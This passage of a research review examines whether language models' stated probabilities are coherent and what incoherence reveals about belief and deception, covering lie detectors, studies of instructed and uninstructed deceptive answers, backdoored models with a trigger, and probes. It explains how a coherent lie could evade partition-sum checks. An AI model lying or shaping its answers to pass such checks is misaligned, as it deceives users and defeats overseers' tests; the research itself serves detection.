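Each hypothesis is coherent, but the most probable answers are incoherent together because they come from different hypotheses. The answers for A and B come from hypothesis 1, which has the largest weight, 0.4, while hypotheses 2 and 3 give different answers from each other. For "A or B", hypotheses 2 and 3 both give 30%, so that answer has a combined weight of 0.6 and is the most probable.

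Suppose the model uses these answers as prices for bets that pay 100 dollars. It buys a bet on A for 30 dollars and one on B for 40, and sells a bet on "A or B" for 30. If A or B occurs, the model collects 100 dollars on one bet and pays out 100 on another. If neither occurs, no bet pays. The model has paid 70 dollars and received 30, so it loses 40 dollars whatever happens. The contradiction also shows up in the partition sum. The three hypotheses give "neither" 30%, 70% and 70%, so the model answers 70%, and its probabilities for A, B and neither add up to 140% instead of 100%.

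A person who was unsure which hypothesis was correct would do better to average their forecasts. This gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is coherent because the average of coherent forecasts is always coherent. Goldstein mainly argues that finding the most probable statement about an event's probability is a different task from estimating that probability.

### Testing the premises

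The third premise requires that no hypothesis hold half the weight. If one held more than half, greedy selection would choose its answer to every question, and the answers would be coherent. The answers could also be coherent without the agreement that the fourth premise requires. If hypothesis 3 gave B 30% instead of 10%, it would give "A or B" 50% and no longer agree with hypothesis 2. The model would then answer 30%, 40% and 70%, which is coherent. Goldstein's argument requires agreement on only one of the events one could ask about, so it shows that some set of questions would elicit incoherent answers, but not that questions about any particular partition would.

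If the system draws its answers at random, they will sometimes be incoherent even when one hypothesis has most of the weight. In the example, three separate draws would be coherent only about 17% of the time. But this incoherence is noise, and the averages over many draws approach 21%, 25% and 46%.

To test whether averaging helps, Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question about a stock five times, with random sampling on, and averaged the answers before looking for a Dutch book. The arbitrage profit fell only modestly, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. A model that sampled from Goldstein's three hypotheses would give the same answer about A all five times only 1.5% of the time. The third premise therefore seems false for this model on these questions.

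Goldstein would not expect a next-word predictor to have coherent probabilities. He argues that training text contains varied claims about likelihood, so a good predictor should spread its probability over many numbers. He also argues that training penalizes extreme predictions. But models now get further training after they learn to predict text, and many reason before they answer. Their reasoning can vary from run to run and still reach the same number.

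If GPT-OSS-120B is nearly certain of its answers, the second premise is probably false too. Suppose a model answers k questions, and its most probable answer to each has more than 1 − 1/k of the weight. The hypotheses under which at least one of these answers is wrong must then have a total weight below 1. All k answers are therefore right under at least one hypothesis, so they are coherent. For 14 questions the threshold is about 93%, and the probabilities of answers that come out the same five times in a row will mostly exceed it. Yet GPT-OSS-120B's answers were still incoherent, so its next-token probabilities are probably not consistent with the meaning of the questions.

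Goldstein allows for this possibility. He says that for readers who reject semantic coherence, his result becomes the conditional claim that if next-token probabilities respect meaning and are uncertain enough, the written answers will be incoherent. That claim is correct, but it doesn't explain the incoherence that Andrews and Sarkar measured.

The argument also doesn't explain incoherent first-token probabilities. Suppose A and B are exclusive, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". With greedy selection, it answers no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B", which is a contradiction. But its first-token probabilities are semantically coherent, because 0.4 and 0.4 add up to 0.8. The argument therefore applies to what a model writes, including verbalized probabilities, but not to the average partition sum of 0.71 that Li and colleagues found with Qwen's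 first-token readout.

Even where the argument applies, the incoherence could be very small. In Potash's test, the median gap between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other judgments was 0.3 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. The larger gaps in other models had different causes. GLM 5.3's gaps came mostly from changes in wording, while DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exactly coherent on most items but consistently incoherent on a few.

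Goldstein also exempts questions that a model answers within one conversation. If its earlier answers of 30% for A and 40% for B are visible, the most probable continuation about "A or B" may well be 70%. Andrews and Sarkar's results support this. When they put all 14 events in one prompt, the arbitrage profit fell almost to the level rounding alone would cause. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but pairing less closely related events made the answers less coherent.

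A model could also avoid the problem across sessions by averaging the hypotheses internally and then writing "21%" with near certainty. Goldstein accepts this is conceivable but thinks training works against it. The repeated answers from GPT-OSS-120B show that a model can be nearly certain of a number, but they don't show that it reached the number by averaging.

### Authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy attributes the problem to the next-token probabilities, not to how the system chooses among them. Training text might include 100 passages about some claim from each of two writers. One always asserts the claim, writing formally in 80 passages and casually in 20. The other always denies it, writing formally in 20 and casually in 80.

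| | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that assert the claim | 80 | 20 |
| Passages that deny the claim | 20 | 80 |
| Best prediction that a passage asserts it | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A perfect predictor of this text gives the claim a probability of 0.8 when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is casual. A bettor can sell the predictor a unit bet on the claim at the first price, buy it back at the second and keep 0.6, whether or not the claim is true. In general, if each author uses their favored style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the two probabilities are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, and the bettor keeps ρ. The arbitrage profit per unit of total stake is ρ/2, or 0.3 in the example.

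Suppose formal text asserts a claim 80% of the time and denies it 20% of the time, and casual text does the reverse. Within either style, a model that matches these frequencies gives the claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. But if one user asks formally about the claim and another asks casually about its negation, both get 0.8, for a total of 1.6. More data or a larger model would not fix this, because 0.8 and 0.2 are the true frequencies in the text.

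This example also weakens Goldstein's second premise. He expects that training a model to predict text accurately will push it toward semantic coherence, since people who accept A usually accept "A or B" as well. But when people who disagree also write in different styles, the most accurate predictor answers the same question differently depending on the style of the text it is continuing.

One objection is that conditioning on style is good reasoning, because style is evidence about who wrote a passage. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that a user who asks a question casually hasn't provided any evidence about the claim, because the user is free to choose the style. The bettor also makes the same profit however sensible the reasons for the two prices were.

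The reply is convincing because the objection and the bet concern different probabilities. The figure of 0.8 is an excellent estimate of how often formal passages assert the claim, but not of how likely the claim is to be true. If the two authors are equally reliable, the right answer to both users is 0.5. If the formal author is usually right, the answer should be higher, but still the same for both.

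Dragonevskiy looked for this pattern in four small open models by asking the same questions in Russian with yes/no answers and in English with true/false answers. The probability a model gave the same statement differed between the two formats by an average of 4 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model. The theorem would lead us to expect such differences, but, as he says, matching a pattern to a theorem afterwards does not test the theorem. A model may also understand one language better than the other.

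The theorem does not explain contradictions between answers to questions in the same style, such as Andrews and Sarkar's 14 questions about a stock. It also describes a model trained only to predict text, but further training could reward the model for answering both users alike. Dragonevskiy has tried this in small experiments.

### What incoherent answers say about belief

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a model's responses may not correspond to its "true" beliefs. A model that gives incoherent answers might have no settled belief about the question, or it might have one that the readout distorts. Each session or role might also have its own beliefs.

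Goldstein uses his result to question whether models have beliefs. On a common philosophical view, a system has beliefs only if attributing beliefs to it explains its behavior well, which requires a minimum of coherence. People are incoherent too, but Goldstein thinks noise or biases acting on underlying beliefs can explain their errors. He argues that a model's next-token probabilities explain what it writes better than any set of beliefs does.

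A model writes "30%" because "30%" was probable text, but a belief could be part of what made that text probable. Similarly, explaining a person's speech in terms of nerve signals does not show that the person has no beliefs.

Better evidence that models lack settled beliefs comes from questions about which they have little information. Dragonevskiy found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities. But when he asked which of two mountains was higher or which of two rivers was longer, the median arbitrage profit was above 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a pair of questions. The model may have no settled belief about such comparisons and instead produce an answer that depends on the question's wording.

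That explanation does not fit every subject. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) asked models each of 175 questions 20 times. The questions were short and clear, and had high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, because even a coherent agent may vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or the agent is indifferent. Another language model then grouped the 20 answers by position, so that no single agent could sincerely hold the positions of two different groups. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means complete agreement. These models seem to have settled positions on many matters, though the study did not test their probabilities.

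Li and colleagues' two readouts of Qwen erred in opposite directions on the same questions, which is the best evidence that readouts distort beliefs. If Qwen had one belief about each label, at least one readout measured it incorrectly. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have genuine internal representations. Researchers have also trained classifiers, called probes, to estimate from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. These estimates sometimes differ from what the model writes.

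*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists conditions that an internal estimate should meet to count as a belief: it should usually be true, fit with the model's other estimates, occur across different subjects and help to produce the output. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also want it to guide action. Goldstein doubts that any internal estimate can meet this last condition, because a model selects text by its probability and not by weighing beliefs against desires. But his doubt depends on his argument that the resulting choices must be incoherent.

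### Which entity should be coherent?

Several writers defend the idea that each session has its own beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users interact with a virtual entity tied to one conversation rather than with the model itself, and that this entity has "quasi-beliefs". *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) instead attributes beliefs to the character in the conversation, which one or more models may sustain together with the user.

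Beckmann and Butlin (2026) provide some evidence in *Where is the Mind?* that a conversation forms a unit. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as conscious and changed only the model's stored internal record of its own earlier replies, leaving the text as it was. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the change and a "language model" all ten times after it. Something besides the visible text therefore connects one reply to the next.

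Separate believers may reasonably disagree if they have different information. Beckmann and Butlin imagine two users who give separate sessions of the same model credible but inconsistent accounts of a recent event. There is no reason to expect probabilities combined across the two sessions to add up to 1.

Treating the sessions as separate believers does not excuse most of the incoherence in the tests. Before the central bank question arrives, a session that will be asked about a rate cut is identical to one that will be asked about a rate rise, so the second session's answer shows how the first would have answered the same question, apart from random variation. If the two answers are incoherent, each session was disposed to give incoherent answers from the start. The excuse holds only if the question itself carries information, or if a session has no belief until it gives its first answer.

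A change of role is a better excuse for incoherent probabilities, so Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed. But a model that plays a role does not necessarily take on new beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used probes to study models that played historical figures. According to Beckmann and Butlin, even convincing role-play left the models' internal representations of truth largely intact. Those representations changed more when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, made a model behave badly in general.

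Such a change does not necessarily produce a new character with coherent beliefs either. Graham and colleagues tested models trained on narrow tasks and found that they took up to 2.3 times as many incompatible positions as ordinary models. One model, trained on facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. This looks more like a confused association than a character with its own beliefs.

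Someone who relies on the probabilities should expect coherence from whichever entity is responsible for the answers. A company that offers one forecasting service to all its customers has to honor every price the service quotes, so its probabilities should be coherent across sessions, even if each session is a separate mind. A novelist who asks for an optimist's forecast and then a pessimist's doesn't need the two to be coherent with each other.

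### Telling the explanations apart

Three tests could help to distinguish a missing belief, a distorted one and a belief that belongs to a role:

| Test | No settled belief | A belief distorted by the readout | Separate beliefs for each role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about all the outcomes in one chat, in different orders | The first answer shapes the rest, so the final set depends on the order | The order makes little difference | The order makes little difference while the role stays the same |
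| Compare several readouts | They disagree in no regular way | Each has a regular error, and correcting it makes the numbers coherent | They agree within a role and change together when the role changes |
| Use a probe to estimate the probability of each outcome | The estimates are incoherent | The estimates are coherent even when the written numbers are not | The estimates are coherent within each role but differ between roles |

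Coherent answers within a single chat don't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three allow them. Repeating a question doesn't settle this either, because GPT-OSS-120B could give identical answers in two ways. It might have a settled belief about the stock that the readout distorts, or it might follow the same procedure each time without having any belief about the stock beforehand.

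A probe is also a readout and can have its own errors. If its estimates were coherent, a tester would still have to change the internal activity behind them and see whether the written probabilities changed accordingly. Without this test, the tester could not rule out that the probe had detected information that the model contains but does not use when it answers.

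## What incoherence can show about deception

A model that has beliefs could also misreport them. A speaker lies by stating something it believes is false. *Tall Tales at Different Scales* applies this definition to language models and treats a lie as a contradiction between what a model says and what it believes. Deception is an attempt to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. It doesn't require a lie, since a selection of true statements can also mislead.

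Both definitions require a belief contrary to what the speaker says or implies. A model that misreads the inflation figures and sincerely gives a rate cut a probability of 0.8 has made an error but has not lied. A model can also be incoherent without such a belief. The models in the previous sections contradicted themselves with no apparent reason to mislead.

### How a lie can break the sum

Suppose a model believes that the central bank has a 0.7 chance of leaving its rate unchanged, a 0.2 chance of cutting it and a 0.1 chance of raising it. The company that runs the model sells an investment that pays off if rates fall, so the model has a reason to exaggerate the chance of a cut:

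| | No change | Cut | Rise | Partition sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| A lie about the cut only | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| A lie that changes the other answers to fit | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

If the model misreports one probability and leaves the others unchanged, the sum changes by the size of the misreport, here 0.6. A tester could notice this without knowing what the bank will do or what the model believes.

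The total does not show which answer is the lie. A model that believed the probabilities were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 would give the same three answers if it exaggerated "no change" to 0.7.

The third row is a more serious problem. These answers are coherent, so no test of the three numbers alone can distinguish them from the sincere forecast of someone who expects a cut. If every session includes the same motive, the model can lie this way without seeing its other answers, by answering each question as someone who expected a cut would. A tester can make this harder by asking about more events, such as mortgage rates and bond prices, because the model then has to adjust those answers too. But a model that consistently follows a false distribution will pass however many questions the tester asks.

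Honest models also give probabilities that don't add up to 1 across a partition. Li and colleagues found an average partition sum of 1.14 for Jev when it had no motive to mislead, so a small lie could easily go unnoticed. A lie can even make a model look more coherent. If its honest answers were 0.8, 0.24 and 0.1, which add up to 1.14, lowering the first to 0.66 would bring the total to 1.

Scoring the forecasts does not remove the motive to lie. Predd and colleagues note that a strictly proper scoring rule encourages honesty, but it works only if a good score is among the reporter's goals. In the example, the model's own probabilities give an expected Brier penalty of 0.46 for its honest answers and 1.18 for the coherent lie. The model may still lie if it gives more weight to selling the investment than to its score.

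### Deceptive answers that models rate as false

The most detailed evidence on stated probabilities under deception comes from *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), in which models rated each of their own answers for belief and commitment. Belief was how likely the answer was to be factually correct, and commitment was how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not it was true. Each rating had ten categories, scored from 0.05 to 0.95.

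The main tests used three open models (Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash) and three collections of prompts. ThoughtCrime supplied 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each, DeceptionBench 300 scenarios with conflicting motives or outside pressure, and MASK 334 items about known facts and disinformation. Some instructions called for a false answer, some for a correct and persuasive one, and some only for an answer. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, then read the question, the reasoning and the answer, and flagged any answer that it classified as deliberately misleading.

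In one scenario, Qwen had to help sell counterfeit luxury goods to buyers who wanted the real thing. It suggested describing the goods' luxurious qualities without naming a brand. It gave this answer a commitment of 0.75 but a belief of 0.05.

That pattern was common. When the instructions asked for a false answer, either stated plainly or made to sound honest, average belief in the deceptive answers ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, while average commitment ranged from 0.21 to 0.52. Telling Qwen to express maximum certainty raised its commitment on ThoughtCrime from 0.44 to 0.85, but its belief stayed low, at 0.07 before and 0.05 after.

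The ratings might just reflect the instruction to be wrong. To test this, Asad and colleagues showed each answer to the same model in a fresh session, with the original question but without the instruction or the earlier ratings. On ThoughtCrime, Qwen and GPT-OSS still gave the falsehoods they had been told to produce an average belief of about 0.05. On the other two collections, removing the instruction usually raised belief, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27.

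Belief was also lower for deceptive answers when nobody had asked for a falsehood. These are the averages under the neutral instruction:

| Model and collection | Commitment: deceptive, other | Belief: deceptive, other | Belief in a fresh session: deceptive, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.56, 0.74 | 0.35, 0.81 | 0.46, 0.77 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.46, 0.63 | 0.26, 0.71 | 0.16, 0.77 |
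| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.61, 0.63 | 0.58, 0.80 | 0.56, 0.81 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.57, 0.64 | 0.26, 0.75 | 0.29, 0.78 |

Commitment differed much less between the two groups, so it is a poorer warning sign, but it does seem to matter to readers. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt and preferred one, it was the answer with higher commitment in 37 of 47 cases.

In their summary, Asad and colleagues report that low belief detects deception with scores of up to 0.99 when the deception is instructed and 0.89 when it is uninstructed. The scores measure how well low belief separates deceptive answers from others, with 0.5 being chance. The uninstructed scores are better evidence than the 0.99, which pools answers given under different instructions. A detector could do well on that pooled test just by recognizing when the model had been told to answer falsely. The uninstructed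 scores don't mix instructions to answer falsely with ordinary ones. In the detailed results, they are 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM.

The signal was weaker or absent in several cases:

- **GLM on DeceptionBench** gave its deceptive answers an average belief of 0.58, which accounts for its low score of 0.72.
- **GPT-OSS** rarely deceived without being told to. On DeceptionBench, it gave its 27 deceptive answers with usable ratings an average belief of 0.78, slightly higher than for its other answers.
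- **Backdoored models** had learned to answer factual questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger. Two of them, triggered by a female name, gave their false answers average beliefs of 0.84 and 0.87. For one of these, a version of Qwen2.5-72B, the detection scores were close to chance.

The backdoored models may have come to believe the false answers when the trigger was present, in which case they were not lying. Or they may have learned to misreport their beliefs in the ratings as well as in the answers. The ratings do not show which explanation is correct.

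Even the successful cases depend on GPT-5-Nano's judgment of what is deceptive. It agreed well with human annotators, but three other models agreed with it on only 70% to 82% of a sample of 600 answers. The belief question also fits some prompts poorly. A sales strategy or a choice in an ethical dilemma isn't factually correct or incorrect, so a low rating may mean that the model considers the answer wrong in some other sense.

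The models often expressed doubt when asked for a probability, which matters for partition sums. A model could assert that a cut is coming and, when asked separately, give a cut 0.2, no change 0.7 and a rise 0.1. These probabilities sum to 1, so a test that looks only at them would miss their conflict with the assertion. A check on the sum might be more useful for models trained to manipulate the ratings, which Asad and colleagues did not test.

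### Contradictions between simple and complex questions

Other researchers look for deception in a model's answers to questions instead of in its stated probabilities. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector that asks a model a fixed set of yes/no questions after a conversation and feeds the answers to a simple statistical classifier. The idea is that a model that has just lied will answer some of the questions differently from an honest one. The classifier learns these differences from examples, so the answers don't have to contradict each other.

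Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, test models directly for contradictions. They give a model a shuffled list of facts about who can contact whom, such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres". The facts form a chain from one person to another, but sometimes one link is missing. They ask the model whether the first person can reach the last. If a link is missing, they then ask, in the same conversation, about a shorter part of the chain with the same gap.

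Wu and colleagues calculate two scores from the answers. The "deceptive behavior" score is the probability that the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right, on the theory that its answer to the short question shows what it believes. The "deceptive intention" score compares accuracy on complete and broken chains, and shows whether the model leans toward inventing connections or denying them. To cancel out any preference for "yes" or "no", they also ask each question in negated form, for example whether one person *cannot* contact another.

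Wu and colleagues tested 16 models on chains of 3 to 80 people. For most models, the behavior score and the intention score both rose as the chains became longer, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. Wu and colleagues grant that neither score alone proves deception. A high behavior score could reflect a lack of ability on long chains, and a high intention score could reflect a systematic mistake. They argue that high scores on both are strong evidence of deception.

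However, inability can also produce high scores for both intention and behavior. A model might follow chains of up to 20 people correctly but assume that any longer chain is connected. With 80 people, it would be right about complete chains and wrong about broken ones, which gives a high intention score. If the follow-up covered 20 people or fewer, the model would answer it correctly, which gives a high behavior score. It would get both scores without saying anything it believed to be false. Reversing the wording would not rule this out, because the model assumes a connection rather than favoring the word "yes".

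One of their experiments also suggests that the behavior score does not track the motive to mislead. They told GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B that the user strongly suspected a connection, which gave the models a reason to agree. The intention score shifted toward inventing connections, but the behavior score hardly changed. Chain length affected contradictions far more than the pressure did.

### Stated probabilities and actions

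If we suspect a model of deception, its actions may be a better guide to its beliefs than its words. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* points out that beliefs are harder to infer this way for language models than for people. People's investments and other choices reveal a lot about what they expect, whereas most of a language model's behavior is more text.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets up such choices for models in four clinical settings. The model reads a patient's details and states the probability that the patient has a condition. In a separate session, it gets the same details and chooses what to do. The researchers know the correct diagnosis but don't have to assume anything about how the model weighs a missed disease against an unnecessary treatment.

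Their first test checks whether the model's action contains information about the patient that its stated probability does not. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a probability of 0.3 each, and 60 of them are ill. It treats 100 of them, of whom 45 are ill, and leaves the other 100 untreated, of whom 15 are ill. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and they could also be coherent if it gave 0.7 to "not ill". But the treated patients were ill three times as often as the untreated ones, although the model gave them all the same probability, so its choices seem to reflect information that its stated probabilities omit.

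The second test checks whether beliefs guide actions. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift toward actions that are more useful when the patient is ill. Without this test, a model that chose both its probabilities and its actions at random would pass.

Yamin and colleagues found that models' actions revealed information missing from their stated probabilities, although the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. This doesn't show that any model hid something, because a model might round its probabilities, or follow a rule such as treating everyone with a certain symptom without working out what the symptom implies. Yamin and colleagues deliberately count the information in such a rule as part of the model's belief.

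A model that lies systematically could also pass both tests. If it always reports half its probability of illness, patients with different probabilities still get different numbers, in the same order. Its choices then look like those of a doctor who believes the lower numbers but is more worried about missing a disease. A negation pair could expose this lie if the model halved only the probability of illness. If it believed a patient had a 0.8 probability of being ill, it would report 0.4 for "ill" and 0.2 for "not ill", which add up to 0.6 instead of 1.

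### When the context changes the belief

Many of these methods find out what a model believes in one context and use that belief to judge what the model says in another. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) object in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that changing the context may change the belief, in which case the model would be sincere in both contexts.

Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of this claim, even when the researchers told it to stop role-playing. When the instructions said "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, it didn't hold on to the identity in the same way. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie, even though it looked like one.

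Role-play causes the opposite problem, because a model may say false things without expecting anyone to believe them. In one MASK scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who assures the president that a facility is secure after a breach. It wrote the answer like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and gaze. Larger and newer Google models mostly judged the MASK prompts implausible as real instructions. If a model is writing fiction, its low belief in a character's words is not evidence of deception, just as a novelist who writes a lying character is not lying.

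This objection affects the two belief ratings in *Confidently Deceptive* differently. A low rating in a fresh session doesn't show what the model believed in the original one. The rating that accompanied the answer avoids this problem but may echo the instructions or the role. Qwen's ratings show that this happens. When told to answer falsely, Qwen also gave low belief ratings to many answers that GPT-5-Nano had not flagged, then rated them considerably higher in a fresh session. Low ratings in both sessions are therefore better evidence than a low rating in only one, though they don't rule out fiction.

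With a partition sum, the tester can keep the scenario and motive the same in every session and vary only the outcome asked about. They therefore don't have to assume that a belief from an honest session carries over to a deceptive one. If the scenario convinces the model that a cut is likely, coherent answers would be the right result, since the model would not be lying.

### Negation pairs inside the model

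A method that reads beliefs from a model's internal activity might avoid the model's misreports. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search, which tries to find such beliefs by using the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. The method does not need to be given correct answers.

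For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they give the model two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and record its internal activity for each. They subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the answer word itself is less visible. A probe then turns each record into a probability that the text is true. Calling these p⁺ and p⁻, training looks for a probe that minimizes the average of

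(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalizes an incoherent negation pair. A probe that always answered 0.5 would incur no penalty from this term, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities toward 0. The total penalty is 0.01 for the pair (0.9, 0.1), 0.25 for (0.5, 0.5) and 1.45 for (0.9, 0.9).

Across ten collections of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favoring one answer word. These averages cover five of the six models, because the sixth had trained on most of the questions. A test more relevant to deception put wrongly answered questions in front of each new one. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. The model's internal activity still contained the correct answers when its output was more often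 wrong. But the model was probably imitating the earlier mistakes, which is different from trying to deceive someone.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the penalty does not identify only beliefs. For any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, a probe can give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to one group and the reverse to the other. Its penalty is then exactly zero because the probabilities in each negation pair are coherent, even though they don't indicate which answer is true.

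The theorem shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested what training finds. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Many of the probes learned to detect which word was added, and accuracy on whether the reviews were positive fell to chance. In another test, each prompt mentioned whether a character, Alice, thought the review was positive, and the probes learned to detect her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Simpler methods that look for the most prominent difference in the activity, without using the negation rule, gave similar results, which suggests that the rule had little effect on what the probes learned.

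*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix this by grouping similar activations and removing the differences between groups before training the probe. This can remove a distraction such as "Banana", but a probe could still satisfy the coherence penalty by tracking any property that remained. Replacing negation pairs with larger partitions would not solve this either. Probabilities that reflect Alice's opinion about which of three outcomes will occur can add up to 1 just as well as those that reflect the model's own, so coherence doesn't show whose opinion a probe has found.

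*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight newer probes and finds that many still fail when the model plays a character with false beliefs. It also checks whether probes mistake improbable text for lies. In one test, a model earns points for false answers over many rounds, so that the next false answer becomes more probable than the true one. A probe that relied on improbable wording would label the true answer a lie and the false answer honest.

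### The missing experiment

No published study appears to compare partition sums in honest and deceptive conditions. The closest idea is in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which uses "coherence" to mean how well related texts predict one another. On hard mathematics problems, a weak model detected deceptive solutions better with this measure than by judging them directly. According to the paper, this is because a deceptive solution has to avoid true statements that would expose it, so it looks plausible alone but unlikely beside related solutions. Whether something similar happens to separately stated probabilities is unknown.

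Li and colleagues' 60 medical items, whose labels amount to "yes", "no" and neither, would suit such an experiment. A tester could ask about each label in its own session under five conditions:

| Condition | What the prompt adds | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Nothing | Measures the model's usual partition sum |
| Irrelevant story | A story of similar length with no motive to mislead | Measures the effect of a longer prompt |
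| Instructed lie | An instruction to make "yes" seem more likely than the model believes | Guarantees a reason to lie |
| Motive only | The model's operator sells the treatment and gains from a "yes" | Tests uninstructed deception |
| Sincere character | The model plays someone who already believes in the treatment | Separates lying from a change of belief |

The irrelevant story is necessary because Andrews and Sarkar found that even a remark about coffee made a model less coherent. The tester should also repeat every question to estimate how much the answers vary between repeats, and compare each item's total with the total from the model's honest answers to that item instead of with 1.

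The individual answers matter as much as the total. If "yes" rises and the other two don't change, the model has told an isolated lie, and the sum will rise too. If the other two fall to compensate, the sum will look normal, and only a comparison with the honest answers will reveal the change. The sincere character should also produce this second pattern, so the experiment might not distinguish a careful lie from a sincere change of belief.

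Even if lies usually raised the partition sum, a high sum would be weak evidence of a lie in practice. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that high sums can also accompany ignorance. Suppose 10 of 1,000 forecasts are deceptive, and a threshold on the sum flags 8 of them along with 10% of the 990 honest ones. Of the 107 flagged forecasts, 99 would be honest.

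## Ways of making the probabilities coherent

A developer can reduce incoherence by correcting a model's numbers, asking the questions differently, or changing the model's training. All three can bring a partition sum closer to 1, but the evidence is more mixed on whether they also make the probabilities more accurate.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The repair that takes the least work keeps the model unchanged and either divides its answers by their total or projects them onto the nearest coherent set of probabilities. Of the two methods, only projection is guaranteed to improve the Brier score whichever outcome occurs. But projection can reduce a small probability to exactly 0, as it did with the forecast (0.8, 0.6, 0.1), and if the third outcome then occurs, the log penalty is infinite. Division would give that outcome a probability of 0.067, so it is safer when rare events must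 not be ruled out.

Which repair is more accurate depends on how the error arose. Division works better if the model inflates every answer by the same factor, as Wang and Stengel-Eskin assume in DINCO, while subtraction works better if it adds the same amount to every answer. Jev's errors follow neither pattern. Li and colleagues found that its negation pairs were too high by 0.13 on average when its probability for the label was between 0.3 and 0.7, but by only 0.01 when that probability was within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

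Dragonevskiy tried projection on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using 206 pairs of statements about real subjects. On negation pairs, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2%. On pairs that give the same statement in two wordings, it fell from 50.0% to 46.8%. The fall is compatible with the guarantee, because accuracy depends only on whether each answer is on the right side of 0.5. Suppose a true statement gets 0.6 in one wording and 0.2 in another. Projection moves both to 0.4, which lowers the total Brier penalty from 0.80 to 0.72 but makes both answers wrong instead of one.

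Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster that corrects each forecast using related questions. It works in three steps:

1. It writes questions that are logically related to the original one, such as its negation.
2. It asks the underlying model for the probability of each, separately.
3. It finds the coherent probabilities that guarantee the largest improvement in the log score, and returns the one for the original question.

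For a statement and its negation, this amounts to averaging two estimates of the statement's probability in log-odds. If the model gives 0.5 to the statement and 0.6 to its negation, the second answer implies 0.4 for the statement, and the corrected forecast is about 0.45.

The corrected forecasts can still contradict each other. Suppose a model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three wordings of one question. If the system corrects the first answer using the second, and the second using the third, it returns about 0.55 and 0.65. Applying the system to its own output reduces the remaining gap but quickly becomes expensive. Paleka and colleagues estimated that running all ten of their checks would cost about $0.02 per question for one round and $2,500 for four, even with the cheap model GPT-4o-mini, so they tested only a few checks.

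This table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on the news questions before correction and after four rounds of each kind. The "weighted average" correction picks a related event B and adjusts P(A) toward the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), using a new B each time. All rows except the last give the average guaranteed improvement in the log score, so lower numbers mean greater coherence:

| | Original | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Weighted average |
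|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation pairs | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Two wordings | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Limits on P(A and B) | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
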